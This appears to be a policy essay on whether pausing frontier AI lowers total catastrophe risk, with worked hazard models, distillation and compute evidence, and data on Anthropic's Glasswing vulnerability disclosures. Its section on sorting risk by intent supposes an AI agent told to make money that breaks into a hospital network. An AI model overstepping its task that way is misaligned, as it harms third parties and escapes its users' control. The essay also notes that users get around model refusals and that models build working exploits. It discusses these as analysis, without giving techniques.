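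How closely GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview depends on the test. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. But if the six-to-seven-month lag in Barry's index is counted back from GLM-5.3's release, the model matches closed models from early 2026, before Mythos Preview appeared. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has a commercial interest in calling GLM-5.3 dangerous.

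Withholding Mythos Preview didn't keep all comparable models from the public. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-5.5 the same month, and AISI counts both models among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen. A follower could learn from GPT-5.5 without using Mythos Preview. The episode shows that one company acting alone can't hold back an ability for long, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen if all the leading companies withheld their models together.

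A joint policy might still leave out open-weight developers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary review of cyber risk covers certain closed frontier models but apparently not open ones. If open-weight developers independently matched the closed models, they could release capabilities that the companies under review had held back.

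The spread of an ability doesn't always cause immediate harm. By 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. Blanco reports that AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open-weight models. But a month is a short time, and investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used. In a controlled test, Epoch AI showed that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for about $1,000 for each of six versions.

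### How much followers depend on leaders

A slowdown could affect open-weight models more if their developers rely on frontier companies. One way they do so is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The developer can give its model a skill this way without repeating all the research and experiments that first produced it.

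In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) describes distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy. According to the agencies, Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. By mid-2026, Z.ai had collected billions of tokens (fragments of text) from GPT-5.5.

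If the agencies are right, an analyst who relied on followers' training costs would underestimate how much harder progress would be without frontier models to copy. DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for one training run leaves out the cost of acquiring data from other companies' models. The low computing figure for Kimi K2.5 may also leave out work that other companies did first.

Some of the advisory's details are doubtful. For example, it lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until September 2025. The agencies wrote the advisory to urge American companies to block distillation, and they don't estimate how good the Chinese models would have been without distillation.

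Delays at Z.ai suggest more directly that losing access to frontier outputs can slow a follower even while the frontier continues to advance. The company had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about three trillion parameters, in November 2026. One source told The Business Times that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation contributed to the delay. New American restrictions on computing power could push the release into 2027.

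Slowing the frontier would not necessarily remove that access. If governments banned larger training runs but companies continued to sell their current models, followers could still distil those models. This would help them catch up with the frozen frontier, but would help them much less to pass it. Withholding new models would deny followers better models to distil. Neither policy would stop distillation from open-weight models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which is on the agencies' list of models that Moonshot used.

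Followers also need advanced chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Chinese companies have made up some of the difference by using American chips in data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is intended to restrict this by requiring licences.

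Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. People familiar with the company told The Business Times that if it loses overseas computing power entirely, it expects to keep releasing new models, but a year or more apart. If each release still brought the same improvement, its progress would slow by at least half. The forecast of longer gaps comes from anonymous sources, and the company might find ways to use its remaining chips more efficiently.

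A worldwide limit on new chips would soon have a large effect on training. New computing capacity is growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the total stock grew at the same rate, then one year after a halt to new chips the world would have 40% of the computing power it would otherwise have had. The limit would affect attackers much less, because running a finished model takes only a small fraction of the computing power used to train it.

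### Biological models need less computing power

Some AI systems work with biological data instead of ordinary text. They can predict a protein's shape, suggest new proteins or estimate how a change in DNA would affect an organism. These abilities help researchers develop medicines, but a skilled attacker might use them to make a pathogen more dangerous.

Training biological AI models takes far less computing power than training a frontier language model. ESM3, a leading protein model from 2024, took about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations. Evo 2, a DNA model from 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about nine trillion DNA letters, which implies roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations. These totals are about a sixtieth and a thirtieth of the estimate for GPT-5. A cap that stopped only training runs larger than GPT-5's would still allow much larger biological models than either.

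Governments could set a separate, lower compute limit for models trained mainly on biological sequences. An American executive order from 2023 required developers to report such models if training used more than 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the 10²⁶ threshold for general models (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*). ESM3 and Evo 2 both exceed the lower threshold. But the order, since revoked, only required reporting, and a ban at that level would also stop a great deal of useful medical research.

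These models are cheap, but it is less clear how much they help an attacker. Peppin and colleagues concluded in December 2024 that neither specialised biological tools nor the language models of the time posed an immediate risk. Protein predictors, for instance, could not account for conditions such as temperature and acidity. Both kinds of model have improved since, but an attacker must still make a design work in a laboratory.

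Frontier AI probably affects this risk indirectly. Bogaart and colleagues found that biologists acknowledge using language models almost as much as specialised AI tools, for tasks such as reviewing research and writing code. A better language model might help someone run a specialised tool or interpret its results. Freezing language models would prevent this extra help, but the specialised tools and biology itself would continue to advance.

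A pause on frontier AI could therefore prevent many attacks by novices but have less effect on attacks by well-trained teams, which probably matter more in a model like Binder's.

### Does misuse level off or keep rising?

One argument for a pause is that uplift largely follows the frontier after a lag. Frontier companies discover what AI can do, and followers then reproduce it using distillation and cheaper methods. If the frontier stops, open-weight models eventually run out of new abilities to copy. Misuse risk rises until they catch up and then levels off, so the pause prevents the increases that would otherwise have followed.

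The opposing argument is that AI's help to attackers would keep spreading even if frontier development slowed. Attackers already have capable models that nobody can recall, and post-training, better tools and advances in biology will make those models more useful. On this view, a pause on the frontier would do little to limit attackers, but would delay the more capable AI that could have protected people from them.

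The disagreement is mainly about what happens after followers catch up. For hacking, the evidence suggests progress would slow but not stop. Open-weight models have stayed several months behind the frontier, and their developers have struggled when they lost access to frontier outputs or expected to lose chips. But GLM-5.3 shows that post-training can improve a model without a larger base model. The case that a frontier slowdown would limit risk is weaker for biology, because the most relevant specialised models need neither a frontier language model nor a frontier-sized training run.

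A simple model shows how much this difference matters. Let F(t) be the yearly misuse hazard that would result if attackers had unrestricted access to the best frontier model at time t. If they rely on open-weight models that follow after a lag L, the actual hazard from AI is

h(t) = F(t − L)

If the frontier freezes at time T, h keeps rising until T + L and then stays at F(T). This assumes that open-weight models reach the frontier's level and stop there, and that attackers can't get past the safeguards on closed models.

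Suppose the lag is one year and today's open-weight models add 0.2 percentage points to the annual chance of a catastrophic attack. Unrestricted access to today's frontier models would add 0.4 points, and this figure rises by 0.2 points each year unless the frontier freezes. The table gives the average hazard in each year after a freeze begins. In the last column, open-weight models catch up after a year and then keep raising the hazard at half the previous pace, as they might if Moonshot's forecast were typical of followers.

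| Year | Frontier continues | Frontier freezes and misuse levels off | Frontier freezes but followers continue at half pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Total, in percentage points | 3.50 | 1.90 | 2.70 |

The freeze makes no difference in the first year, because open-weight models are still catching up with abilities the frontier already had. After that, the benefit grows every year. Over five years, the freeze removes 1.6 of the 3.5 points if misuse levels off, but only 0.8 if followers continue at half pace. These totals cover a fixed five years, and the comparison changes if protection would have arrived sooner without the freeze.

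If the freeze also made catching up take two years instead of one, the five-year total in the levelling-off case would fall only from 1.9 points to 1.8. In this example, the total therefore depends more on whether followers can continue past the frozen frontier than on how quickly they reach it.

A delay shorter than the lag between frontier and open-weight models ends before it affects the open-weight models, so an analyst can treat the hazard from them as the same with or without the delay. Several of the best pauses in Bostrom's results last less than six months, which is about how far open-weight models currently lag in hacking. For a pause of several years, the analyst needs to assume a lower misuse hazard than there would be without the pause, although the hazard may still rise during the pause.

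The example assumes that danger rises smoothly with ability. If the main danger comes from a single ability, such as reliably guiding a novice through laboratory work, the timing of a pause matters much more. Freezing the frontier just after a closed model gained the ability would leave followers a working model to imitate, and an open-weight version could arrive about a year later despite the pause. To prevent that spread, the freeze would have to come before any closed model had the ability, when there might be no attacks yet to show that the ability was dangerous.

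## Does delay lengthen or shorten exposure before protection arrives?

A freeze on frontier AI might also delay protective capability, meaning AI-based defence that lowers the hazard from other threats, for example by detecting an outbreak or fixing a software vulnerability. The fixed five-year total in the last example leaves out this possibility. If people remain exposed until that defence arrives, the hazard should be added up over all the years until then. A policy can lower the hazard in each of the next five years and still raise this total by adding more years of exposure.

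### Adding up risk by level of technology

Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer a general argument that slowing down does not reduce the total. They begin by assuming that the hazard rate δ depends only on the level of technology, A, which covers everything that makes the world more or less dangerous. Cumulative risk, X, is the hazard added up over all future time:

X = ∫ δ(A) dt

The probability that humanity survives is exp(−X). To see how speed affects it, they change variables and add up the hazard over levels of technology instead of over years. If technology advances at speed v, it takes dA/v years to cross a small step dA, so dt can be replaced by dA/v:

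X = ∫ δ(A) × (1/v) dA

Cumulative risk is the hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there, summed over all levels. Speed affects only the time, so halving the speed at every level doubles the time spent there and doubles the cumulative risk.

Slowing everything down either raises cumulative risk or makes no difference. If the hazard doesn't fall towards zero quickly enough, X is infinite and a catastrophe is certain at any speed. If it does, X is finite and the danger eventually passes, so moving slowly only prolongs it.

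People living through an acceleration might believe the opposite, because they would see the yearly hazard rise sooner than expected. Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the mistake by imagining a shock that returns the world to its 1924 state. The yearly hazard may have been much lower then, but humanity would live through the twentieth century's nuclear standoffs again.

The argument so far gives no reason to expect that safety lies ahead. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give one by adding a government that can give up some consumption to reduce risk. As in Jones's 2023 model, people become less willing to accept risk as they grow richer, so the government spends more on safety. The hazard first rises with technology and then falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this pattern an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve that economists use for pollution.

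In the simulation, the hazard is about 0.1% a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years. Humanity's chance of long-term survival is about 65%, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises it by about 0.7 percentage points. A ten-year standstill at today's hazard would lower it by a similar amount. A ten-year delay would make up for this loss if it reduced launch risk, which the simulation leaves out, by about one percentage point.

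### When slower is safer

The result applies only if everything that affects the hazard speeds up or slows down together. A freeze on frontier AI would let legislation, vaccine manufacturing and most laboratory biology continue at their usual pace, so the result would not apply to it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that supporting vaccines while discouraging pathogen engineering may well reduce pandemic risk more than changing the pace of all research.

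They also give an example in which safeguards improve with time and not with technology. The hazard is A × x, where x stands for policies and tools that make any technology safer, and

x = (1 + t)^(−2)

If technology grows as A = (1 + t)^k, the hazard is (1 + t)^(k − 2). When k is below 1, the hazard summed over all time is 1/(1 − k), so the chance of survival is 37% if technology stands still, 26% if k is 0.25 and 14% if k is 0.5. When k is 1 or more, the sum is infinite and catastrophe is certain. Slower growth improves survival because technology only adds danger in this model, and safeguards have more time to outpace the danger.

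Risk may also come from the speed of change. An experiment with an unknown technology can be dangerous once, when somebody first tries it, and trying many at the same time may be worse than trying them in turn. To allow for this, Trammell and Aschenbrenner multiply the hazard by v^ζ, where ζ (zeta) measures how strongly danger grows with speed. Cumulative risk then depends on speed through

v^ζ × (1/v) = v^(ζ − 1)

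If ζ is zero, doubling the speed halves the total risk of crossing a given range of technology. If ζ is one, as in Jones's models of AI risk, speed makes no difference, because doubling it doubles the yearly risk but halves the number of years. If ζ is two, doubling the speed doubles the total risk, so slowing down is safer.

A government that responds well to danger can weaken this effect, because faster and riskier progress gives it a reason to spend more on safety. How much this helps depends on the safety measure. Monitoring sewage for new pathogens can protect against ten simultaneous experiments as easily as against one, but ten laboratories each need their own safety equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their formula overstates the benefit by treating all safety spending as if it worked like sewage monitoring.

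Stopping permanently differs from slowing down because humanity never reaches the levels of technology beyond the stopping point. If all the danger comes from developing new technology, a permanent stop is the safest path. If existing technology is also dangerous, a permanent stop makes a catastrophe inevitable because the hazard continues at a constant rate, though at 0.2% a year the average wait would be 500 years.

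Trammell and Aschenbrenner released a later version in December 2025 and wrote in its abstract that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog post, quotes a passage in which the safest rate can be finite if danger grows more than proportionally with speed, but stays above zero as long as existing technology poses any risk.

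Even if the safest speed is above zero, it can be slower than the current one. Suppose that crossing a dangerous stage takes two years at normal speed. Existing technology adds a risk of 1% a year at any speed. The speed of change adds a further risk that grows with the square of the speed and is 4% a year at normal speed. The total at normal speed is then 2 × 5%, or 10%. At half speed, the stage takes four years but the speed-related risk falls to 1% a year, so the total is 4 × 2%, or 8%. At a quarter of normal speed, the stage takes eight years at 1.25% a year, so the total is 10% again.

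*AI acceleration*, a newsletter article, draws a stronger conclusion from the 2024 version and suggests that slowing AI progress may be the biggest risk of all. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that their results are not an argument against regulating the use of risky technologies, since strict regulation is one of the main ways growth reduces risk in their model. They also warn that bad policy could reduce or reverse the benefit of going faster, and cite researchers who think current policy on existential risk is far from optimal.

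### A worked example

A simple calculation shows why the timing of a delay matters so much for AI-enabled misuse. Suppose the yearly hazard from attacks is 0.2% today and will rise to 1% once AI can help attackers, which is about to happen. At the normal pace, AI takes another two years after that to provide protection that ends the hazard.

| Policy | Years at 0.2% | Years at the later hazard | Total before protection |
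|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 0 | 2 at 1% | 2% |
| AI advances at a third of the speed | 0 | 6 at 1% | 6% |
| Five-year stop after AI can help attackers | 0 | 7 at 1% | 7% |
| Five-year stop before AI can help attackers | 5 | 2 at 1% | 3% |
| The same early stop, with better defences | 5 | 2 at about 0.18% | 1.35% |

As sums of yearly hazards, the totals slightly overstate the probability of an attack.

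The late stop is the worst option because it keeps the world at the more dangerous level for longer. The table assumes the hazard stays at 1% during the stop, but it could rise if open-weight models keep improving. Stopping early is less harmful, but if nobody uses the extra time, it still raises the total from 2% to 3% because it adds five years at today's hazard before the same two dangerous years.

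In the last row, people use the early stop to build defences that halve the later hazard every two years. After five years, that hazard has fallen from 1% to about 0.18%, so the total is 5 × 0.2% plus 2 × 0.18%, or 1.35%. The early stop beats no delay only if the defences at least halve the later hazard in those five years.

With defences improving at this rate, a stop of about three and a half years is best, giving a total risk of 1.3%. After that, another year at today's hazard adds more risk than the improved defences remove. A ten-year stop would be slightly worse than no stop at all.

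Even with the same defences, the late stop increases total risk. If these defences halve the 1% hazard every two years while AI stands still, the total is about 2.7%, compared with 2% if AI continues and protection arrives in two years. A late stop lowers the total only if defences halve the hazard in less than about 1.4 years.

The rule behind these results is simple if U is the date when AI can help attackers and P is the date when protection is in place. The exposed period lasts P − U years. A policy that postpones U by u years and P by p years changes its length by

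p − u

A five-year stop that begins before AI can help attackers delays both that help and the protection against it, so the exposed period stays the same length. If the stop begins after attackers already have that help, it delays only protection and lengthens the exposed period by five years. If protection does not depend on frontier AI, an early stop delays only the attackers' help and shortens the exposed period.

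### Why biological risk could rise first

*AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026), a post on an online discussion site, disputes the idea that hurrying towards superintelligence would save humanity from engineered pandemics. Its author accepts that an aligned superintelligence could prevent them, but argues that AI will first speed up biology in general and bring humanity closer to knowing how to make a pathogen that could kill everyone.

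Refusing to help bioweapon makers would not solve this problem. Users find ways around refusals, and at least one competitor will probably release a model with weaker safeguards. The post's main argument would hold even if every model refused every such request, because an attacker could use knowledge that legitimate scientists had gained with AI's help. Biologists cannot advance their science without learning the dangerous parts too.

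The author also dismisses the common question of whether attack or defence is easier in biology. Humanity currently has almost no ability to make a pathogen that would cause extinction, so the risk from one is close to zero. Once people know how to make one, the risk is above zero even if defenders have the advantage. If learning how would otherwise take a century, and AI compresses a century of progress into ten years, the danger could arrive by 2036.

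This does not yet contradict Trammell and Aschenbrenner, because the author compares risk per year and they compare total risk over the whole period of risk. The author allows that biological risk in 2036 with AI might be no higher than it would be in 2126 without it. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the two comparisons can give opposite results, since faster growth can raise the risk per year but leave fewer years of risk.

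The disagreement is about whether safeguards would keep pace with faster science. The author says faster science would leave less time to notice dangers and for policymakers to respond. If so, protection depends partly on how much time has passed, as in the example where safeguards improve with time. One commenter objected that this assumes AI speeds up biological research but not the work of managing it. AI could plausibly help officials analyse data faster, but it is less clear that it could make legislatures or international negotiations ten times as fast.

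According to the post, biological risk is also smallest if very little time passes between AI that accelerates research and superintelligence that can prevent attacks, but a short gap leaves little time to make the superintelligence safe. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* describes the same tradeoff. Building superintelligence before other dangerous technologies might spare humanity from facing them unprotected, but the lost time for safety research could cancel out the benefit.

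The worked example counts only attacks before protection arrives, so it leaves out the conflict between lowering launch risk and lengthening exposure. In Binder's main example, the first year of waiting lowers launch risk from 20% to 18.1%, while a year at the dangerous level adds about 1% of risk from attacks. Waiting is therefore worthwhile at first, even though it lengthens the exposed period.

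Commenters made two main replies. One commenter argued that developers can release a powerful model in stages so that the people who protect systems can use it before attackers do, and gave Claude Mythos Preview as a successful example. Another argued that people can steer AI as well as speed it up or slow it down. Developers could train models on data for monitoring outbreaks, and governments could use those models to spot early signs of biological attacks. The second commenter agreed with most of the post and thought these measures would gain a lot of time, though probably not an unlimited amount.

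Another commenter disputed the starting point and guessed that some governments could already make such a pathogen but did not want to. If that is right, the main danger from AI is that it gives this ability to people who do want to use it. Restricting access would then matter more, and slowing science as a whole would matter less.

### How much a head start achieved in software

Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic shared Mythos Preview, gives some evidence on the first reply. Anthropic's May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), covers the first weeks of work with about 50 partners, several of whom said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 security flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model.

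Organisations that fix their own code can move quickly, but much of the world's software depends on open-source projects, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. For these projects, AI greatly sped up only the search for flaws. Somebody still had to confirm each flaw was real, report it, write a fix (a patch) and persuade users to install it.

Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, passed on the figures for 22 May. Anthropic (2026) published newer ones on 2 November.

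| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the backlog tripled. Claude models had found almost 38,000 possible flaws by November, and outside security firms had checked only 6,376 of them. Anthropic says this human checking is what limits the pace. In May, it said some maintainers had asked it to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to write patches.

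VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a lower figure, counting only 217 fixes among the almost 38,000 findings. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, attributes the difference to how fixes are counted. The 217 are entries that Anthropic's public ledger lists as fixed, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they answered the report. Dividing by all the findings also understates the repair rate, because maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them.

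Neither count includes the flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco repaired in their own products, because outsiders can't see those repairs. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier responded to the May results by objecting that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. Anthropic is withholding the details because a public description of an unpatched flaw would help attackers.

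Some of the backlog is not dangerous. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, often because maintainers had asked for everything. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that the lead developer of curl received 45 reports and had assessed 34 by early November. Of those, 19 were not security flaws and six were real but minor. Large numbers of false reports can delay protection by taking up time that maintainers need for real ones.

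VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws it could credit to Anthropic. The flaws may have been of little use to attackers, or the patches may have come in time. The count excludes flaws that are still secret.

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains the order in which the company has since widened access. Selected partners got access first. The public then received Claude Fable 5, which blocks work that could serve either attack or defence. From August, business customers could use the stronger Mythos 5 to scan their own code. They receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but cannot give the model other instructions. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that the company combined its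 access programmes into three tiers in October.

Staged access delays when attackers get help without delaying the defenders' work, so it shortens the exposed period. This works only until another developer releases a comparable model, which in this case took less than five months. On 8 September, shortly after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's parameters, Anthropic's ledger listed 202 flaws as fixed. Even if the true number was three times the listed one, as it was in November, most of the flaws Anthropic had found were probably still open.

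The small lead from the staged release of Mythos Preview reduced the number of flaws available to attackers. It was more useful to companies that could repair and update their own products than to open-source projects. The commenter who praised the release said that a small lead would be enough to patch everything Mythos Preview could find, which was too optimistic for open-source software. A longer lead would have helped more, provided maintainers also had the staff to use it.

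### Why biological defences take longer

A developer can often test a software patch in hours and copy it to millions of computers almost for free, whereas a vaccine needs human trials, factories and a way to reach everyone. Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome, but regulators didn't authorise it until about eleven months later. An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved only those few days, though AI might also shorten the trials or help factories produce doses faster.

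One commenter on *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* argued that defenders should eventually win in cybersecurity, except against attacks that trick people, but that nobody knows whether they would win in biology. Programmers can rewrite faulty code, but defenders against biological attacks may have to protect people as well as the plants and animals people depend on.

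Faster AI reduces the total risk by a smaller proportion when part of the work on a defence takes a fixed time. Suppose that AI needs two years to design a biological defence after it can help attackers, and that trials, production and installation take three more years regardless of AI's speed. If the risk is 1% a year, the total is 5%. Doubling the speed of AI reduces the total to 4%, a fall of a fifth. If the defence worked as soon as AI had designed it, the same change would halve the total from 2% to 1%. A pause on AI that began after the design was finished would not add to the risk, because the remaining work could continue during the pause. Bostrom's pause after AGI is available would not add to it either, if developers let defenders use the system before deploying it widely.

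Some defences, such as filtering indoor air and monitoring sewage, don't need better AI. Both can work against pathogens that nobody has seen before, and people already know how to do them. The obstacles are money, construction and public support, so the effect of a delay depends on when people start building these defences.

Suppose a programme of filters and monitoring takes five years to complete and would then end the hazard. AI will be able to help attackers in two years, or in seven if governments first pause its development for five years. The hazard is again 0.2% a year before AI can help attackers and 1% a year afterwards.

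| When people start building | Total without a stop | Total with a five-year early stop |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| When AI can first help attackers | 5.4% | 6.4% |

If people start building protection today, the stop lets them finish before attackers get any help from AI, which removes more than two-thirds of the risk. If they wait until the danger is obvious, the stop increases the total risk, because they still face the full 1% hazard for five years, on top of five extra years at today's hazard. The same commenter pointed out that even COVID-19 had not led to large investments in air filtering or sewage monitoring, and that the United States was worse prepared for a pandemic than before.

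## Which accounting boundary should a delay model use?

An accounting boundary is the rule by which an analyst assigns a risk to AI or to the background. There is a reasonable case for each of four rules:

- **Intent:** if a person means to cause the harm, the risk is background. It is AI risk only if nobody meant it.
- **Tool:** if AI materially helped, the risk is AI risk, whoever intended the harm.
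- **Effect:** if the delay would change the risk, it is AI risk. Otherwise it is background.
- **No boundary:** the analyst adds up all the risk on each path to launch and compares the totals.

### Two paths to launch

Suppose governments can let developers launch superintelligence in two years, or pause frontier AI for five years so that the launch comes in seven. Threats unrelated to AI carry a hazard of 0.1% a year, and misuse of AI that is already public adds 0.2% a year. Further frontier progress gives attackers better tools, which adds another 0.4% a year except during the pause, when it adds nothing. The launch itself carries a 4% risk without the pause. If safety research lowers that risk by 10% a year, as in Binder's main example, it is about 2.4% after the pause.

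These figures are illustrative. In the example, humanity never recovers from any catastrophe, and a successful launch ends all the other hazards.

| Source of risk, in percentage points | Launch in two years | Five-year pause, then launch in seven |
|---|---|---|
| Threats unrelated to AI | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Misuse of AI already released | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Misuse made possible by further frontier progress | 0.8 | 0.8 |
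| Launch | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Sum | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| Probability of catastrophe | 5.3% | 5.2% |

The last row converts the hazards and the launch risk into a single probability. For the pause it is

1 − exp(−0.029) × (1 − 0.024) = 5.2%

The pause adds 1.5 percentage points of risk, from five more years at 0.3% a year, and removes 1.6 points of launch risk. Further frontier progress contributes 0.8 points with or without the pause, because the pause only postpones those two dangerous years.

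The two paths are so close that an accounting mistake can change which one looks better. An analyst who leaves misuse out gets a risk of 3.1% with the pause and 4.2% without it, so the pause looks clearly better. An analyst who counts the full misuse hazard of 0.6% against the pause for all seven years gets 7.1% with the pause and 5.3% without it, and so rejects the pause.

### Sorting by intent

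Terrorists tried to make biological weapons long before chatbots existed. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* gives the example of the Aum Shinrikyo cult, whose efforts suffered from a lack of technology and expertise. A better tool can make such a group more capable, but the group is still to blame for what it does. Sorting risks by intent also matches the remedies, since police and DNA sellers can stop a terrorist, while making a superintelligence reliable is an engineering problem. Investigators may also identify an attacker without ever learning which software the attacker used.

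This makes intent a natural rule for assigning responsibility, though not a complete one. A company that carelessly released a dangerous model could share the blame with the person who misused it. Intent also becomes harder to judge as AI does more of the work. If someone tells an AI agent to make money and the agent breaks into a hospital's network, the user did not plan an attack but may have been reckless.

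The rule works badly for a decision about delay because it puts the whole 0.7% a year into a fixed background hazard. An analyst who follows it arrives at 7.1% by counting five years of attacks against the pause, even though those attacks depend on tools nobody would have built. The attacker has the same intentions on both paths, so the analyst can't tell from intent what the pause would change.

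The 7.1% would be correct for a different policy, in which companies keep developing and selling stronger intermediate models and postpone only the launch of superintelligence. Attackers would then get better tools throughout the seven years. To do as well as launching in two years, that policy would have to reduce launch risk to about 0.6%. That is possible, since researchers could study the finished system, but much harder than reaching 2.4%.

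### Sorting by tool

If a model's help was essential to an attack, the model's developer could perhaps have prevented the attack by refusing the request, monitoring the user or restricting access. A company should not be able to leave the deaths from such an attack out of its safety record just because a person asked for the help, and sorting by tool includes them.

Public health researchers make similar judgements about causes they can't observe in individual cases. Aflatoxin, a poison that moulds produce on some crops, raises the risk of liver cancer, but no doctor can tell whether it caused a particular patient's tumour. *Methodological Framework for World Health Organization Estimates of the Global Burden of Foodborne Disease* describes the standard solution of comparing the number of cases at current exposure with the number expected at a lower exposure. Researchers could estimate AI's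 effect on attacks in the same way, without settling what it contributed to each one.

As with cyberattacks, counting every attack in which AI materially helped would overstate AI's effect. *The Expanding Burden of Elevated Blood Pressure in China* calls assigning an event wholly to one cause "categorical attribution" and notes that this seldom suits diseases because most have several causes.

The result of even a proper comparison depends on the alternative chosen. The same paper lists several that researchers use, including the lowest theoretically possible exposure and the lowest feasible exposure. In the two-path example, the theoretical minimum is a world in which attackers have no AI, and the yearly hazard there would be 0.6 points lower. But nobody can withdraw the models already released, so the pause can lower the hazard by only 0.4 points, and only while it lasts.

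The Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates how much illness various risks cause worldwide, uses separate terms for these quantities. *Global, regional, and national comparative risk assessment*, its report for 2015, defines attributable burden as the current disease that lower exposure in the past would have prevented. Avoidable burden is the future disease that a change in exposure now could prevent. For example, some of today's lung cancers are attributable to cigarettes smoked decades ago, and quitting today can't prevent them. An attack using an already published chatbot is attributable to AI, but a pause on new models can't prevent it.

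An analyst who sorts by tool may add misuse to launch risk, since both now count as AI risk. Without the pause, misuse adds 1.2 points to the 4% launch risk, for a total of 5.2%. If the analyst assumes that the pause cuts this total by the same proportion as launch risk alone, the combined risk falls to 3.1%. Adding the threats unrelated to AI gives totals of 3.8% with the pause and 5.4% without it. The pause actually raises misuse from 1.2 points to 2.2, but this calculation shows misuse falling by almost half a point.

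The rule is more useful for setting safety budgets, because it groups together the harms that AI safeguards might reduce. But the size of that group is only a starting point, since a budget should depend on how much risk the money removes, which can vary with the launch date. A safeguard that halved the hazard from AI already released would remove 0.2 points over two years but 0.7 over seven, so the pause would more than triple its benefit.

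Some of the best measures against AI-enabled misuse also reduce other risks. Shulman and Thornley estimate that an American has about a 1% chance of dying in a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster in the next decade. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending on prevention, even if it ignores future generations. Their examples include better protective equipment and prototype vaccines, which could work whether or not an attacker had used AI. If one office counted only the AI-assisted attacks such a programme prevented, and another counted only the rest, both might reject it even though its total benefit exceeded its cost.

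### Sorting by effect

It seems sensible for a government considering a pause to separate what the pause would change from what would happen anyway. *The Green Book (2026)*, the UK government's official guide to appraising public policies, makes a similar distinction between "deadweight", the outcomes that would occur without a policy, and "additionality", the outcomes that occur because of it. If attacks with published models are deadweight, they should not affect the decision.

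A pause can change the yearly hazard, the total over the whole wait, or both. In the example, the yearly hazard from AI already released stays at 0.2%, but the total rises from 0.4 points to 1.4 because the wait is longer. For further frontier progress, the yearly hazard falls to zero during the pause, but the total stays at 0.8 points. An analyst who drops every hazard whose yearly rate stays the same therefore leaves out released AI, whose total the pause raises, and keeps frontier progress, whose total it doesn't change. The result is 3.2% with the pause and 4.8% without it, which makes the pause look much better than it is.

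Sorting by the total gives the right comparison, but like the broadest definition of AI risk, it counts almost all background risk as AI risk. The analyst must also work out the totals on both paths before sorting, and those totals already give the comparison.

The labels would also change with the policy. An attack using a published model would be background risk under a ban on larger training runs, but might be AI risk under a limit on computing power. Such labels may be acceptable for appraising one policy, but they would be useless for tracking AI risk from year to year or for deciding who was responsible for an attack.

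### Comparing total risk

Extinction is equally bad whether the cause is an asteroid, a terrorist using a chatbot or a superintelligence. If the aim is to prevent it, comparing the total probability of extinction for each possible delay is therefore the right method, although a total can't show who is to blame for an attack. Two analysts can disagree about whether an AI-assisted plague is an AI disaster and still agree about when to launch, as long as each counts it once.

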